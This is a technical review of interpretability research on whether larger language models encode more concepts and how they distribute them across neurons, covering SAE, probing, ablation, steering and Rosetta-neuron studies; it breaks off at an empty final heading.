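Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, compared ten Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They ran 26,074 multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects through the models, without marking the answers, and recorded the activation at the last token of each question. They then trained an SAE on the activations of the fully trained 12B model, with 512 dictionary entries and at most one active entry per question.

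A language model labeled each entry after seeing ten questions that activated it. Sawmya and colleagues then tested the label on five other questions that activated the entry and five that didn't. Their list of concepts included only entries whose labels scored above 0.9 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. A label could pass with one false alarm but not with one miss.

Fewer than 5% of the concepts were active in any model below 200 million parameters, but about 95% were active in the 410M model. In biology, chemistry, physics and mathematics, the share of active concepts rose from at most 10% in the 160M model to at least 90% in the 410M model. Business concepts appeared more irregularly and only became reliably active above 1 billion parameters. Sawmya and colleagues conclude that a model needs a certain capacity to store these concepts.

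But the experiment doesn't show how many concepts the smaller models encode. The dictionary works only on activations as wide as the 12B model's, and the other models' are all narrower. So Sawmya and colleagues rotated each smaller model's activations into the 12B model's larger space, choosing the rotation that brought them closest to that model's activations on the same questions.

Two scores measure how well each smaller model matches the 12B model. The first compares the overall pattern of similarities between questions, and it was above 0.90 even for the smallest model. The second compares the angles between pairs of activations. It was only 0.34 for the 14M model and rose sharply from the 410M model onwards, which is also where the concepts seemed to appear. A rotation can't change the angles within a model, so the low score means that small models arrange the questions differently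 from the 12B model. They may lack the concepts or encode them in directions that don't fit the 12B model's arrangement.

Allowing only one active entry makes this problem worse. If under 5% of the concepts are active, thousands of different questions must all activate the same few entries or none from the list. This could happen even if the model distinguished the questions well. For example, if every activation shared a large component after the rotation, the entry closest to that component would always be the active one, and weaker differences between physics and law would have no effect.

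Other evidence makes it unlikely that the small models have so few concepts. The 70M model has a French neuron, and Bereska and colleagues' SAE for one of its layers had about 21,000 live entries. Those entries may not all be real features, but Sawmya and colleagues' dictionary could not have detected that many, because only 211 of its entries were ever active during its training.

The short list also explains why the curve is flat above 410 million parameters, because the share can't rise much further once nearly all the entries have been active. Under the quantization model too, small models would already learn most of a list of broad school subjects, and larger models would go on to learn rarer things that aren't on it. So the plateau isn't evidence that the total number of concepts stopped growing.

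Some of the labels are questionable. "Free Radicals and Psychoanalysis" counts as a chemistry concept. The sudden appearance of history at 410 million parameters depends on only three entries, and none of their labels mentions history. Sawmya and colleagues labelled them "Social Dynamics and Influence", "Comparative Analysis" and "Ethical and Cultural Positions".

Sawmya and colleagues also applied the dictionary to 25 checkpoints from the training of the 12B model. Fewer than 3% of the concepts were active during the first 1,000 steps, and more than 99% were active at the end, after 143,000 steps. The share fell by 32 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, then rose by 56 points by step 40,000.

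This comparison needed no rotation between models, but the dictionary was still built from the fully trained model. If training moved a concept to a new direction, the dictionary would miss it at earlier checkpoints. The dip looks more like this kind of reorganisation than like the model forgetting and relearning a third of the concepts. Sawmya and colleagues mention reorganisation as a possibility. They also found a few physics and law concepts active from the first training steps, when the model had learned almost nothing, so a dictionary entry can evidently be active before the model has learned the concept in its label. The curve is therefore better evidence of when the activations came to resemble their final form than of when the model learned each concept.

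### What small models fail to keep

In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) first worked out what should happen in a simpler setting. They then added a known feature to the training data and tested each model for it separately, which avoids the need for a shared dictionary.

They start from the standard formula for the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

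loss = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

More data shrinks the last term but not the middle one. So a small model trained on unlimited data can still have a higher loss than a large model trained on a finite amount. Huang and colleagues wanted to know which parts of the data account for this gap.

Their simple setting is a mixture of 32 regression tasks. Each task has its own features, and they fall off in importance, the j-th being proportional to 1/j². The network passes every input through a shared layer of N units, then uses a separate output for each task. Huang and colleagues proved that the best network keeps the N features with the highest utility, where

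utility = how often the task occurs × the feature's importance within the task

Suppose one task makes up 99% of the examples and another makes up 1%. The common task's features have utilities of 0.99, 0.99/4, 0.99/9 and so on, while the rare task's best feature has a utility of 0.01. The common task's ninth feature has a utility of about 0.012, and its tenth has slightly less than 0.01. A network therefore needs ten units to learn even one feature of the rare task.

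In this example, the nine-unit network does not retain the rare task's feature, however often the task appears in training. A rare example shifts the weights towards that feature, but training on the common task then shifts them back, because the same unit is more useful for the common task. In the wider network, the common task's important features already have enough units, so its updates become weak and the rare feature can persist until the next rare example.

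To test this, Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 steps at a time, then supplied all the missing examples in one batch, keeping the task's overall frequency the same. Narrow networks learned some of the task from each batch and lost nearly all of it before the next, while wide networks retained enough to build on. In the main experiment, training the networks up to ten times longer didn't improve them, so the narrow ones weren't just learning more slowly.

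The simple setting can't show whether larger language models encode more features in total, because it has no superposition. Its network is linear, so a layer of N units keeps exactly N features by design. The experiment does show that a narrow layer leaves out the least useful features, which is consistent with the quantization model.

Huang and colleagues then trained language models with the openly published OLMo design, in five sizes from 4 million to 4 billion parameters. They added two artificial tasks to the ordinary training text, using 100 randomly chosen tokens. In one, the tokens have a hidden order, and the model has to compare two of them. In the other, the model has to add two tokens as if they were numbers on a clock. Each task has 10,000 token pairs, and they kept half for testing so that a model couldn't succeed by memorising the answers.

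Task frequency ranged from about 1,000 examples per batch to one example every ten batches. Larger models learned the comparison task at much lower frequencies than smaller ones. On the addition task, models learned to solve pairs they hadn't been trained on only if they were larger and the task appeared often in training.

Huang and colleagues also looked for the features that solve each task. In models that had learned the comparison task, a token's position in the hidden order corresponded to a single direction in the first layer. They fitted a new probe for this feature to every model, so its direction could differ between models, as long as it lay within the part of the activation space they searched. They found the feature more clearly in larger models, and the models that had it also did well on the test pairs. These results are much better evidence that smaller models lack a concept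 than an inactive entry in a dictionary made for another model.

The weight updates during training supported the same explanation. Huang and colleagues selected the neurons most involved in the comparison task and measured the cosine between the weight update that would improve the task and the update from ordinary text. The cosine averaged 0.10 in the 20M model, with large swings from batch to batch, and about 0.0001 in the 1B model. Random directions overlap less in a space with more dimensions, so the overlap between updates is much like the interference between features, except that it affects learning as well as readout.

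These results suggest that small models leave out rare features rather than represent everything with more overlap, though they may do some of both. The probe searched only the 50 directions in which the activations varied most, so it could have missed a weak trace of the feature in a small model. Huang and colleagues also didn't test models trained far beyond the usual amount of data, so a small OLMo model might learn some of the tasks it missed with more data.

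How often a concept appears in the training text can matter as much as the size of the model. Huang and colleagues point out that adding examples of a task may be a cheaper way to teach it than training a larger model. Two models of the same size could therefore encode different sets of concepts because one was trained on more chemistry and the other on more law. A survey of chemistry concepts would make the first model appear to encode more concepts, even if both encoded the same number overall.

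The planted tasks therefore give good evidence that larger models learn some rare concepts that smaller ones don't, but they can't show how fast the total number of concepts grows. A small model that fails to learn the hidden order may instead use its neurons for finer distinctions in common text, just as the nine-unit network uses all its units for the common task. To measure the total, researchers would have to count those finer distinctions too.

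## Do larger models use more units for each concept?

A larger network has more units, so it could use more of them for each concept. But if it also encodes more concepts, as Huang and colleagues' planted tasks suggest, those concepts may take up the extra units. The number of units per concept could therefore rise, fall or stay the same.

If larger models encode concepts in a more distributed way, they should use more units for each concept. Two kinds of experiment provide evidence about this. One trains a probe to detect a concept and counts how many units the probe needs. The other removes a unit and measures how much worse the model performs.

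### Where the claim comes from

Fong and Vedaldi's *Net2Vec* uses the phrase "more distributedly" to describe self-supervised networks, not larger ones. *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar claim about size. It compares GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) with Google's Gemma 2 (9 billion), using SAEs that other people had trained, and calls the larger model's representation "far denser". A short text activated about 1% of the dictionary entries for GPT-2 Small and between 7% and 38% of those for Gemma 2.

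This is a count of active entries per text, not of units per concept. A text activates more entries if the model detects more concepts in it, even if each concept has only one entry. If GPT-2 Small detected 20 concepts in a sentence and Gemma 2 detected 200, Gemma 2's count would be ten times as high even if both models used the same number of units per concept.

Some of the gap may also come from the SAEs, because whoever trains an SAE chooses how strongly to limit the number of active entries. The two models differ in design and training data as well as size. The post is presented as a small-scale replication of earlier work, and its evidence is too indirect to count for or against the claim.

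### Training a sparse probe

Gurnee and colleagues ran a more direct test on seven Pythia models, which differ in size but not in training text. They labelled text for more than 100 concepts in ten collections. These include the language of a speech, the programming language of a file, parts of speech, capital letters, compound words such as "social security", and facts about people, such as their occupation. They trained the probes as follows:

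1. Run the labelled text through the model and record the activation of every feed-forward neuron in one layer. For a property of a whole text, such as being in French, average each neuron's activation over the text.
2. Keep the 1,024 neurons whose mean activation differs most between examples with the concept and examples without it.
3. Train a logistic regression on those neurons. It gives each neuron a weight, adds up the weighted activations and converts the total into a probability that the concept is present.
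4. Keep the neurons with the largest weights, positive or negative, and train again on those alone. Repeat this with fewer neurons each time, from k = 256 down to k = 1.
5. Score each probe on examples held back from training.

The probe drops neurons gradually because there are too many possible sets to try them all. One layer of the 6.9B model has 16,384 neurons, which makes about 10¹⁹ sets of five. A gradual search can miss the best set, but this probably matters little. For k up to 8, Gurnee and colleagues compared five ways of choosing neurons, including one designed to find the provably best set from a shortlist, and the average scores never differed by more than 0.02.

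The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged examples that really have the concept) with recall (the share of the concept's examples that the probe flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For each model and each k, Gurnee and colleagues reported the score from the best layer, averaged over the concepts in a collection.

### Fewer neurons on average

On average, larger models used fewer neurons for each concept, which is the opposite of what the claim predicts. This trend was clearest for programming languages and facts about people. The number of neurons used for parts of speech and compound words hardly changed with model size, which surprised Gurnee and colleagues. For some of the simplest properties of text, the smallest models seemed to need the fewest neurons.

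Gurnee and colleagues explain part of this with the quantization model, in which models learn rarer features as they grow. Even small models learn parts of speech, so larger models have little more to learn about them. Only larger models learn the occupations of many people, so only they can have a neuron for athletes.

If that is right, some of the average trend doesn't reflect how widely models distribute concepts across neurons. A small model that never learned which people are athletes will score low with one neuron because the concept is missing, not because it is distributed. Suppose a small model scores 0.60 with one neuron and 0.70 with 256, while a large model scores 0.80 and 0.90. The large model does better with one neuron than the small one does with 256, but the extra neurons add 0.10 in both, so neither model concentrates the concept more. It would be fairer to compare how many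 neurons each model needs to come close to its own best score.

The number of neurons needed also varies much more by concept than by model size, so an average across concepts depends heavily on the mix of concepts included. A single neuron was enough to identify French text. Probes for false factual statements kept improving until they used about 1,024 neurons, when they were right 90% of the time. Gurnee and colleagues doubt that these probes found a concept of falsehood and think they picked up a more general reaction to unexpected words.

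Models of similar size can differ too. *What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) compared two coding models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B. It counted the neurons that were active on every prompt containing a given construct, such as Python's `import`, rather than training a probe. Some of those neurons responded to the construct itself, not just to the keyword, which can also appear in a comment. For `import`, `break` and similar keywords, such neurons made up 31% of the total in the Qwen model and 14% in the DeepSeek model.

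These counts depend on the threshold for treating a neuron as active. Wilam tried 0.001, 0.1 and 0.5. The lowest threshold included nearly every neuron, and Wilam used the highest because differences between constructs became clear only at that level. Someone comparing a small model from one developer with a large model from another could easily mistake differences like these for an effect of size. The Pythia models largely avoid this problem.

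### When splitting looks like spreading

Probing can also make a concept look more distributed than it is. In an example from Gurnee and colleagues, a small model might have one neuron for all words in capital letters, while a larger model might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet. A probe for capital letters would then need three neurons in the larger model instead of one, although each finer concept has its own neuron.

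Suppose half of all capitalised words are abbreviations, 30% are constants and 20% are shouting. In the larger model, the abbreviation neuron detects capitalised words with perfect precision but a recall of only 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67. In the small model, the general neuron fires on every abbreviation, but half of the words it fires on are not abbreviations, so its F1 for abbreviations is also 0.67.

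| Concept on the researcher's list | Small model, 1 neuron | Large model, 1 neuron | Large model, 3 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital letters | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Abbreviation in capitals | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The larger model seems more distributed than the smaller one if the list includes "capital letters", but less distributed if it includes "abbreviation" instead. The SAE entry for San Francisco split in a similar way because researchers enlarged the dictionary, whereas here the model's own neurons would divide up the concept.

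The capital-letter neurons are hypothetical, but Gurnee and colleagues found something similar for athletes. Separate neurons responded to the names of players of particular sports, so a probe for "athlete" could score well by adding up their activations. When they looked more closely, they found that most of these neurons respond to anything about their sport, and that the one for ice hockey seems to respond to Canada.

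Checking which neurons activate together can help distinguish splitting from a joint code, in which many neurons together encode the concept and no single one identifies it. If the concept has split by sport, each athlete activates only the neuron for one sport, whereas in a joint code each athlete activates many of the neurons at once. But this test fails when a concept combines simpler ones. A living female footballer could activate neurons for "living", "female" and "football" together, even though each neuron has a plain meaning.

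No one has published a count of how much splitting occurs in the Pythia results. Splitting makes larger models appear to need more neurons, so it weakens the average trend toward fewer. If each concept had been matched to the level of detail that each model uses, the larger models might have needed even fewer neurons.

### More neurons to choose from

The number of neurons could bias the result in the other direction. A larger model has more neurons to search, so the best one may look better just because there are more candidates.

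Suppose a neuron has nothing to do with a concept. Over N examples, its measured correlation with the labels will still differ from zero by chance, with a standard error of about 1/√N. The chance that this correlation exceeds z standard errors is roughly e^(−z²/2). Among n unrelated neurons, about n × e^(−z²/2) will exceed z, and this number falls to 1 when

z = √(2 ln n)

The best chance correlation is therefore about √(2 ln n) standard errors above zero.

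| Model | Feed-forward neurons (n) | √(2 ln n) | Best chance correlation with 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 12,288 | 4.3 | 0.14 |
| 1.0B | 131,072 | 4.9 | 0.15 |
| 6.9B | 524,288 | 5.1 | 0.16 |

The advantage grows slowly, since 43 times as many neurons raise the best chance correlation by less than a fifth. Gurnee and colleagues also scored their probes on new examples, which helps to catch neurons that looked good only by luck. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, measured how well single neurons separate one concept from others by dividing the difference in mean activation by the spread. In one representative model, the best neurons scored about 6 on the examples used to choose them and about 2 on new ones.

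In the Pythia experiment, Gurnee and colleagues used the held-out score to pick each model's best layer, which can inflate the score more for models with more layers. The 70M model has six layers and the 6.9B model has 32. If the layers were equally good and their errors were independent, the best of six would score about 1.3 standard errors too high, and the best of 32 about 2.1. With 1,000 test examples and a score near 0.9, a standard error is about 0.01. The larger model's extra gain would therefore be less than 0.01, too little to explain a clear trend.

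Larger models have another advantage that testing on held-out examples doesn't remove. Many neurons have a weak but real correlation with a concept for incidental reasons, such as responding to a word that often appears near it. If these correlations varied around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best neuron would have a correlation of about 0.43 in the 70M model and 0.51 in the 6.9B model, because the larger model has more neurons to choose from. Both correlations would be just as high on new examples, although neither model would have a neuron dedicated to the concept.

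This concern is realistic because even randomly chosen neurons carry a lot of information. In the comparison of selection methods, one random neuron gave an average F1 of 0.57 and eight gave 0.76. The simplest method, which takes the neurons with the largest differences in mean activation, scored 0.83 with one neuron and 0.89 with eight.

Researchers can remove this advantage by rotating the layer at random and searching for the best direction among equally many rotated axes. If the best neuron merely benefits from the number of candidates, the best rotated axis should do equally well. Gurnee and colleagues ran a test like this on compound words in the first few layers of the 1.0B model, and the individual neurons did better than the random directions. But when they compared model sizes, they used only k random directions as a baseline, without choosing the best of many, so that comparison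 doesn't correct for the number of candidates.

The shortlist of 1,024 neurons probably lowers the larger model's scores at high k, so it is unlikely to explain why that model did better. The shortlist includes half of the neurons in a layer of the 70M model but only a sixteenth of those in a layer of the 6.9B model, so a neuron that is useful only in combination with others could easily be left out in the larger model.

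### Removing one neuron

Unlike the probes, Gurnee and colleagues' ablations suggest that larger models use more neurons for each concept. Removing one neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% in the 70M model, but by only 0.2% in the 6.9B model.

The second neuron probably responds to something other than French, although these look like figures for two French neurons. Gurnee and colleagues don't say what it detects, but the language neurons they illustrate come from the 70M model, while those from the 6.9B model identify types of document, such as US patents. The comparison may therefore be between French and patents. A model's predictions may simply suffer less when it misses that a text is a patent, because patents mostly use ordinary English, while French text needs different words.

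Even for the same concept, removing a neuron could have a smaller effect in a larger model for several reasons. The model may have copies of the neuron. It may spread the concept over many neurons that each represent a small part of it. It may have split "French" into finer concepts, only some of which the removed neuron represented. Or the neuron may respond to the concept but have little influence on the output.

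The neurons for facts about people are an example of the last possibility. Single neurons indicated a person's gender or occupation, or whether the person was alive. But removing them one at a time barely affected how well the model answered questions about these facts. Gurnee and colleagues suggest either that earlier layers had already computed the answer, or that other neurons carried the same information. So a probe can detect a concept from one neuron even when removing that neuron barely affects the model's answers.

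### Copies or a joint code

Redundancy and a joint code both protect a network against the loss of one neuron. Suppose a layer uses 100 neurons to detect French. In a redundant code, each neuron is active on French text and inactive on other text. In a joint code, each neuron is active on 60% of French texts and 40% of others, independently of the other neurons. A majority vote of these 100 neurons classifies about 98% of texts correctly. Removing one neuron makes almost no difference under either code.

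A single neuron identifies the concept every time in the redundant code but only 60% of the time in the joint code, so testing neurons one at a time distinguishes the two cases. Gurnee and colleagues chose to remove neurons that were each good detectors by themselves. If the small effect in the 6.9B model is due to the concept being spread over many neurons at all, the code is therefore more likely to be redundant than joint.

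A sparse probe leaves out redundant copies, so finding all of them would require removing the chosen neurons and searching again, as Gurnee and colleagues point out. If the score stayed high until the 20th round, the model would have about 20 adequate detectors. Such counts for the Pythia models, from smallest to largest, would show directly whether redundancy grows with size, but nobody has reported them.

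*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) used another method to distinguish copies from a joint code. It studied a 125-million-parameter language model with an unusual design, in which many feed-forward units multiply two numbers between 0 and 1. Each of these units is therefore active only when two properties are both present. Removing any one of them typically had no measurable effect, but removing all of them raised the loss by 0.65 nats, which roughly halves the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. These results show that the units matter together, but not whether they are copies.

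Oskin then looked at what the units in a layer write to the residual stream. If unit u has activation hᵤ(t) at token t and writes in direction wᵤ, the total is

Σᵤ hᵤ(t) wᵤ

If all the units are copies of one detector a(t), then each hᵤ(t) equals a(t) times a constant cᵤ, and the total becomes

a(t) × Σᵤ cᵤwᵤ

If the units are copies of each other, their total always points along the same direction, so it has rank 1 however many copies there are. The total has a higher rank if the units do different things, because it then varies along many directions. Oskin removed the units, added back a rank-r approximation of their total, and raised r until the model's performance returned.

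| | First layer | Layers 9 and 10 (of 0 to 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Rank needed to restore performance | 4 (restores 95%) | about 256 |
| Correlation of the best single unit with an operation | above 0.9 | 0.4 to 0.7 |

In the first layer, about 180 units computed each distinct operation, and a single unit could replace them. In the later layers, each operation used 15 to 40 units, and none of them could reproduce it alone. Removing one unit had almost no effect in any of these layers, so that test alone would not have revealed the difference.

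The low correlations for single units point to a joint code here. A high rank doesn't prove that a code is joint, because a layer with 256 unrelated neurons, each encoding its own concept, would also need rank 256. The rank may also overestimate how many directions matter. One pattern accounted for 74% to 90% of the units' variance in each layer, yet restoring it in layer 10 recovered only 3.7% of the lost performance. If the approximation adds the highest-variance directions first, as is usual, it may include many unimportant directions before it reaches the ones that affect performance.

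The number of units also depended on the kind of concept. In layer 10, one unit detected line breaks without error, and for digits and punctuation the best single unit was nearly as good as the whole set, or slightly better. A more abstract pattern, which responded to clause and sentence boundaries, was spread over 21 units. If larger models add mainly abstract concepts like this one, the average number of units per concept could rise even if the models encode simpler concepts the same way.

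Oskin studied one model size with one random starting point, so the experiment doesn't directly test the effect of model size. Training also pushed the units to be sparse and decisive, which may have changed how concepts were distributed across them. But conventional models have the same kinds of activations and weights, so researchers could apply the rank test to small and large Pythia models.

The training objective may matter as much as size. Oskin added a penalty that discouraged units from being active together. A concept that had been entangled across 562 units could then be edited by changing just one, and the model's predictions were no worse. According to Oskin, the penalty rearranged the circuit but did not concentrate the concept. Still, the result shows that two models of the same size can differ greatly in how many units an edit has to change.

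### Equal interventions in models of different sizes

Comparing the effect of removing one neuron across model sizes also assumes that removing one neuron is the same intervention in each model. Wu and colleagues show how such an assumption can create a trend. They studied steering, in which researchers add a direction to a model's activations to make it write about a concept such as Paris. Wu and colleagues computed the direction by subtracting the mean activation on neutral sentences from the mean activation on sentences about Paris.

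With common default settings, steering seemed to work better as models in the Qwen3 family grew from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Three choices together produced this trend:

- **Strength.** Every model received the same multiple of its own raw direction. But the length of that direction ranged from 12% to 27% of the length of the activation, with no regular relation to size, so the actual strength differed between models.
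- **Place.** The settings fixed one layer and one strength for all models, although the best layer was deeper than the one chosen and the best strength varied.
- **Score.** The measure was the probability of the first token of the target word, without comparing it with a control word such as Tokyo.

Correcting any one of these removed the trend. Wu and colleagues then scaled each direction to a fixed share of the activation's length, chose the layer and steering strength using some concepts, and tested on others. Steering worked at every model size. Its effect rose by an estimated 0.31 per doubling of size, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.11 to +0.73, so they detected no trend and don't claim to have ruled one out.

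The interval may even be too narrow. A second analysis used the same corrected procedure with half as many test prompts and found the same slope, but its interval ran from −2.87 to +4.05, about eight times as wide. Wu and colleagues attribute the extra width to the smaller number of prompts, but halving the number would normally widen an interval by a factor of at most about 1.4.

Steering doesn't measure units per concept, but removing a single neuron has a similar problem with strength. One neuron is 1 in 12,288 in the 70M model and 1 in 524,288 in the 6.9B model. That share is 43 times smaller in the larger model, and the effect on the loss was 40 times smaller. The close match is probably a coincidence, since it compares only one neuron from each model. Still, we would expect this result if each model used the same share of its neurons for a concept and removing one neuron did damage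 in proportion to its share.

The larger model would then use 43 times as many units per concept but the same fraction of the network, so whether it is more distributed depends on the measure. To compare the fractions, researchers need to remove the same share of neurons from each model.

In each of 17 models, Wu and colleagues ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the loss for Chinese text, removed a fixed share from the top of the ranking, and measured how much more the loss rose on Chinese than on English.

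| Family | Model size | Extra rise in loss on Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6B | 3.3 |
| Qwen3 | 1.7B | 2.8 |
| Qwen3 | 4B | 3.2 |
| Qwen3 | 8B | 1.9 |
| Qwen3 | 14B | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 | 32B | 2.8 |
| Llama 3 | 1B | 6.0 |
| Llama 3 | 3B | 8.2 |
| Llama 3 | 8B | 9.8 |
| Llama 3 | 70B | 8.8 |

If larger models spread Chinese over a greater share of their neurons, removing a fixed share should do less damage as size increases. The damage did not fall steadily with size in either family. In Qwen3 it fell up to 14B but was higher again at 32B. In Llama it rose up to 8B and was slightly lower at 70B.

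The comparison has several weaknesses. Chinese is a whole language, not one concept, the models within a family come from separate training runs, and the largest ones ran at reduced numerical precision. The results also depend on how neurons are ranked. When Wu and colleagues ranked neurons by how strongly they responded to a language instead of by their effect on the loss, the language-specific damage was no longer statistically significant for Chinese in two of the nine models they retested, both from the Qwen family. For English, it was significant in seven of the nine, compared with only five of 17 under the first ranking.

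## Do single neurons become more or less specific as models grow?

Researchers use probing and ablation to find the neurons that carry a given concept. They can also pick a neuron and look for everything that activates it. If larger models fit more concepts into each neuron, a typical neuron should respond to more unrelated things and be harder to describe. But larger models also have more neurons, so they could have dedicated neurons for more concepts.

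### Describing neurons with GPT-4

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The procedure for each neuron was:

1. Run 50,000 pieces of text through GPT-2 and keep the 20 that activate the neuron most.
2. Show these to GPT-4, with the activations marked, and have it write a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
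3. Give GPT-4 only the explanation and have it predict the neuron's activation on each token of some text.
4. Score the explanation by the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations.

Most explanations scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8, according to OpenAI's summary of the work, which has the same title. In *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report an average score of 0.147 for layer 10. Scores fell sharply when Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to explain neurons in larger models. OpenAI suggests that later layers may be harder to explain, and larger models usually have more layers.

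A neuron can score low because it is polysemantic or because its explanation is too broad. If a neuron fires equally often on five unrelated kinds of rare token and the explanation names only one, the correlation is about √(1/5), or 0.45. If another neuron fires only on French names in legal documents, which are a fifth of all French names, and the explanation is just "French names", the correlation is also about 0.45, even though this neuron is more specific than its explanation. Bills and colleagues noticed that GPT-4's explanations were often too broad, so lower scores in larger models could partly reflect more specialised neurons.

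GPT-4's limits can't account for all of the low scores, however. In layer 10, the researchers searched for directions that GPT-4 could explain well. These directions scored 0.718 on average, higher than about 98.5% of the single neurons. Because the search selected for high scores, the directions aren't a fair sample of the layer, but they show that short explanations can work when a pattern is simple enough.

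A high score doesn't show that the model uses the neuron for the concept in the explanation. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) describes a stricter test for a neuron that supposedly represents years. While the model completes a phrase such as "The year after 1998 is", the researchers replace the neuron's activation with its value on a different input and check whether the answer changes as expected. In their audit, even the highest-scoring explanations were far from faithful.

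### A human test of vision units

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested how well people could predict which images activate a unit in an image network. They compared nine networks, from GoogLeNet (6.8 million parameters) to ConvNeXt-B (89 million), and chose 84 units at random from each. Participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then decided which of two new photographs activated it more. Thirty people judged each unit. The full study collected more than 130,000 answers, about 76,000 of which passed the quality checks.

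Participants were right about 80% of the time, and their accuracy varied little between networks. If they either knew the answer or guessed between two options, 80% correct means that they knew it 60% of the time. They did slightly worse on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet, and training networks on 400 million images instead of one million didn't improve participants' accuracy.

These scores came from an easy version of the test, which used the two photographs that activated the unit most and least in the whole dataset. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues also used photographs with less extreme activations. Scores dropped sharply even when the activations were only slightly less extreme, so participants understood the units' strongest responses much better than their ordinary behaviour.

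The test measures how predictable a unit is, which can differ from how specific it is. If a unit responds to both cats and cars, the examples would probably show both, so a participant could correctly choose a photograph of a car. The networks differ in design as well as size, and the largest is only 13 times the size of the smallest. An average over 84 units would also barely change if a few units became much more specific while most became slightly less so.

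### Neurons that recur in different models

In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of split by studying Rosetta neurons, whose activation patterns recur in independently trained models. If a neuron responds mostly to one feature, another model that learned the same feature may well have a similar neuron. Neurons that mix several features should be harder to match, because each model can mix them differently.

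To find Rosetta neurons in two language models of similar size, the researchers:

1. Ran the same text, about 10 million tokens, through both models and recorded every feed-forward neuron.
2. Aligned the activations by position in the text, because the models divide words into tokens differently.
3. Calculated the correlation between every neuron in one model and every neuron in the other.
4. Kept a pair only if each neuron was the other's closest match, a rule known as mutual nearest neighbours.

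They compared language models from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families, ranging from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters. For vision, they used 50,000 generated images to match image generators with image-recognition models. These models had up to 5 billion parameters.

In both cases, the number of Rosetta neurons grew as a power of the total number of neurons, with exponents between about 0.5 and 0.7. The language models ranged from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons, a factor of 50. With an exponent of 0.6, the largest model would have about 10 times as many Rosetta neurons as the smallest, but their share of all neurons would be only about a fifth as large.

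| Exponent | Growth in Rosetta neurons when neurons increase 50-fold | Their share, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 times | 0.14 |
| 0.6 | 10 times | 0.21 |
| 0.7 | 15 times | 0.31 |

The trend was similar when the researchers required a neuron to match in three families instead of two, or allowed matches that weren't the closest. Untrained networks produced very few matches and no consistent trend. When the researchers shuffled the positions in one trained model, so that its activations no longer corresponded to the same text as the other's, only about 20 to 100 matches remained, again without a trend.

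The rule has no minimum correlation, so a match can be weak. Suppose two models have n neurons each, and the correlations between them are independent random numbers. A pair matches if its correlation is the highest of the 2n − 1 that involve either neuron, which has a probability of 1/(2n − 1). Since there are n² pairs, about n/2 would match by chance. The controls produced far fewer matches, so chance doesn't explain the trend, but some matches in the trained models could still be weak.

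Redundancy could explain part of the fall in the share of matched neurons. If two models each had 20 nearly identical French neurons, and only noise determined which ones were closest, the same formula would give about 10 matches. Redundancy of this kind can at most halve the share, which isn't enough to reduce it to a fifth. Neurons that never activate may also contribute, since they can't match and larger OPT models have more of them.

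### Why the number might grow slowly

Dravid and colleagues explain the power law with a model in which features compete for clean neurons. It builds on the toy model of superposition. For each feature r, they take the neuron most devoted to it and define an isolation score:

s_r = variance in the neuron's activation due to feature r / variance due to everything else

A score of 3 means that the feature accounts for three quarters of the neuron's variance. The argument then runs as follows:

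1. Rank the features by how much they help to reduce the model's loss, and suppose that importance falls as r^(−β), where β is greater than 1.
2. The benefit of isolating a feature is its importance times log(1 + s_r). Raising s_r from 0 to 1 therefore helps as much as raising it from 1 to 3 or from 3 to 7. The logarithm comes from the standard formula for how much information a noisy signal carries.
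3. The total variance of the activations is limited and grows in proportion to the number of neurons, N. This limits the sum of all isolation scores to κN, where κ is a constant.
4. In the best allocation, a little more isolation brings the same benefit wherever it goes, so r^(−β)/(1 + s_r) is the same for every feature that gets any. If r₀ is the rank at which isolation reaches zero, then s_r = (r₀/r)^β − 1.
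5. Adding up these scores gives a total roughly proportional to r₀^β. Because the total can't exceed κN, r₀ is proportional to N^(1/β).
6. A feature produces a Rosetta neuron if its score is above some threshold τ. This holds up to rank r₀/(1 + τ)^(1/β), which is a fixed fraction of r₀. The number of Rosetta neurons therefore also grows as N^(1/β).

For example, let β be 2 and compare a network whose cutoff r₀ is 100 with one that has about four times as many neurons, and therefore a cutoff of 200:

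| Feature rank | Isolation, smaller network | Isolation, larger network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,999 | 39,999 |
| 10 | 99 | 399 |
| 50 | 3 | 15 |
| 100 | 0 | 3 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of 3, the smaller network has 50 Rosetta neurons and the larger one has 100. Features that were already well isolated become about four times cleaner. Most features still have to share neurons, because the network is assumed to represent more features than it has neurons. Dravid and colleagues predict that Rosetta neurons become cleaner while the remaining neurons become more crowded, and they call this separation the neuron polarization effect.

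### How much the model explains

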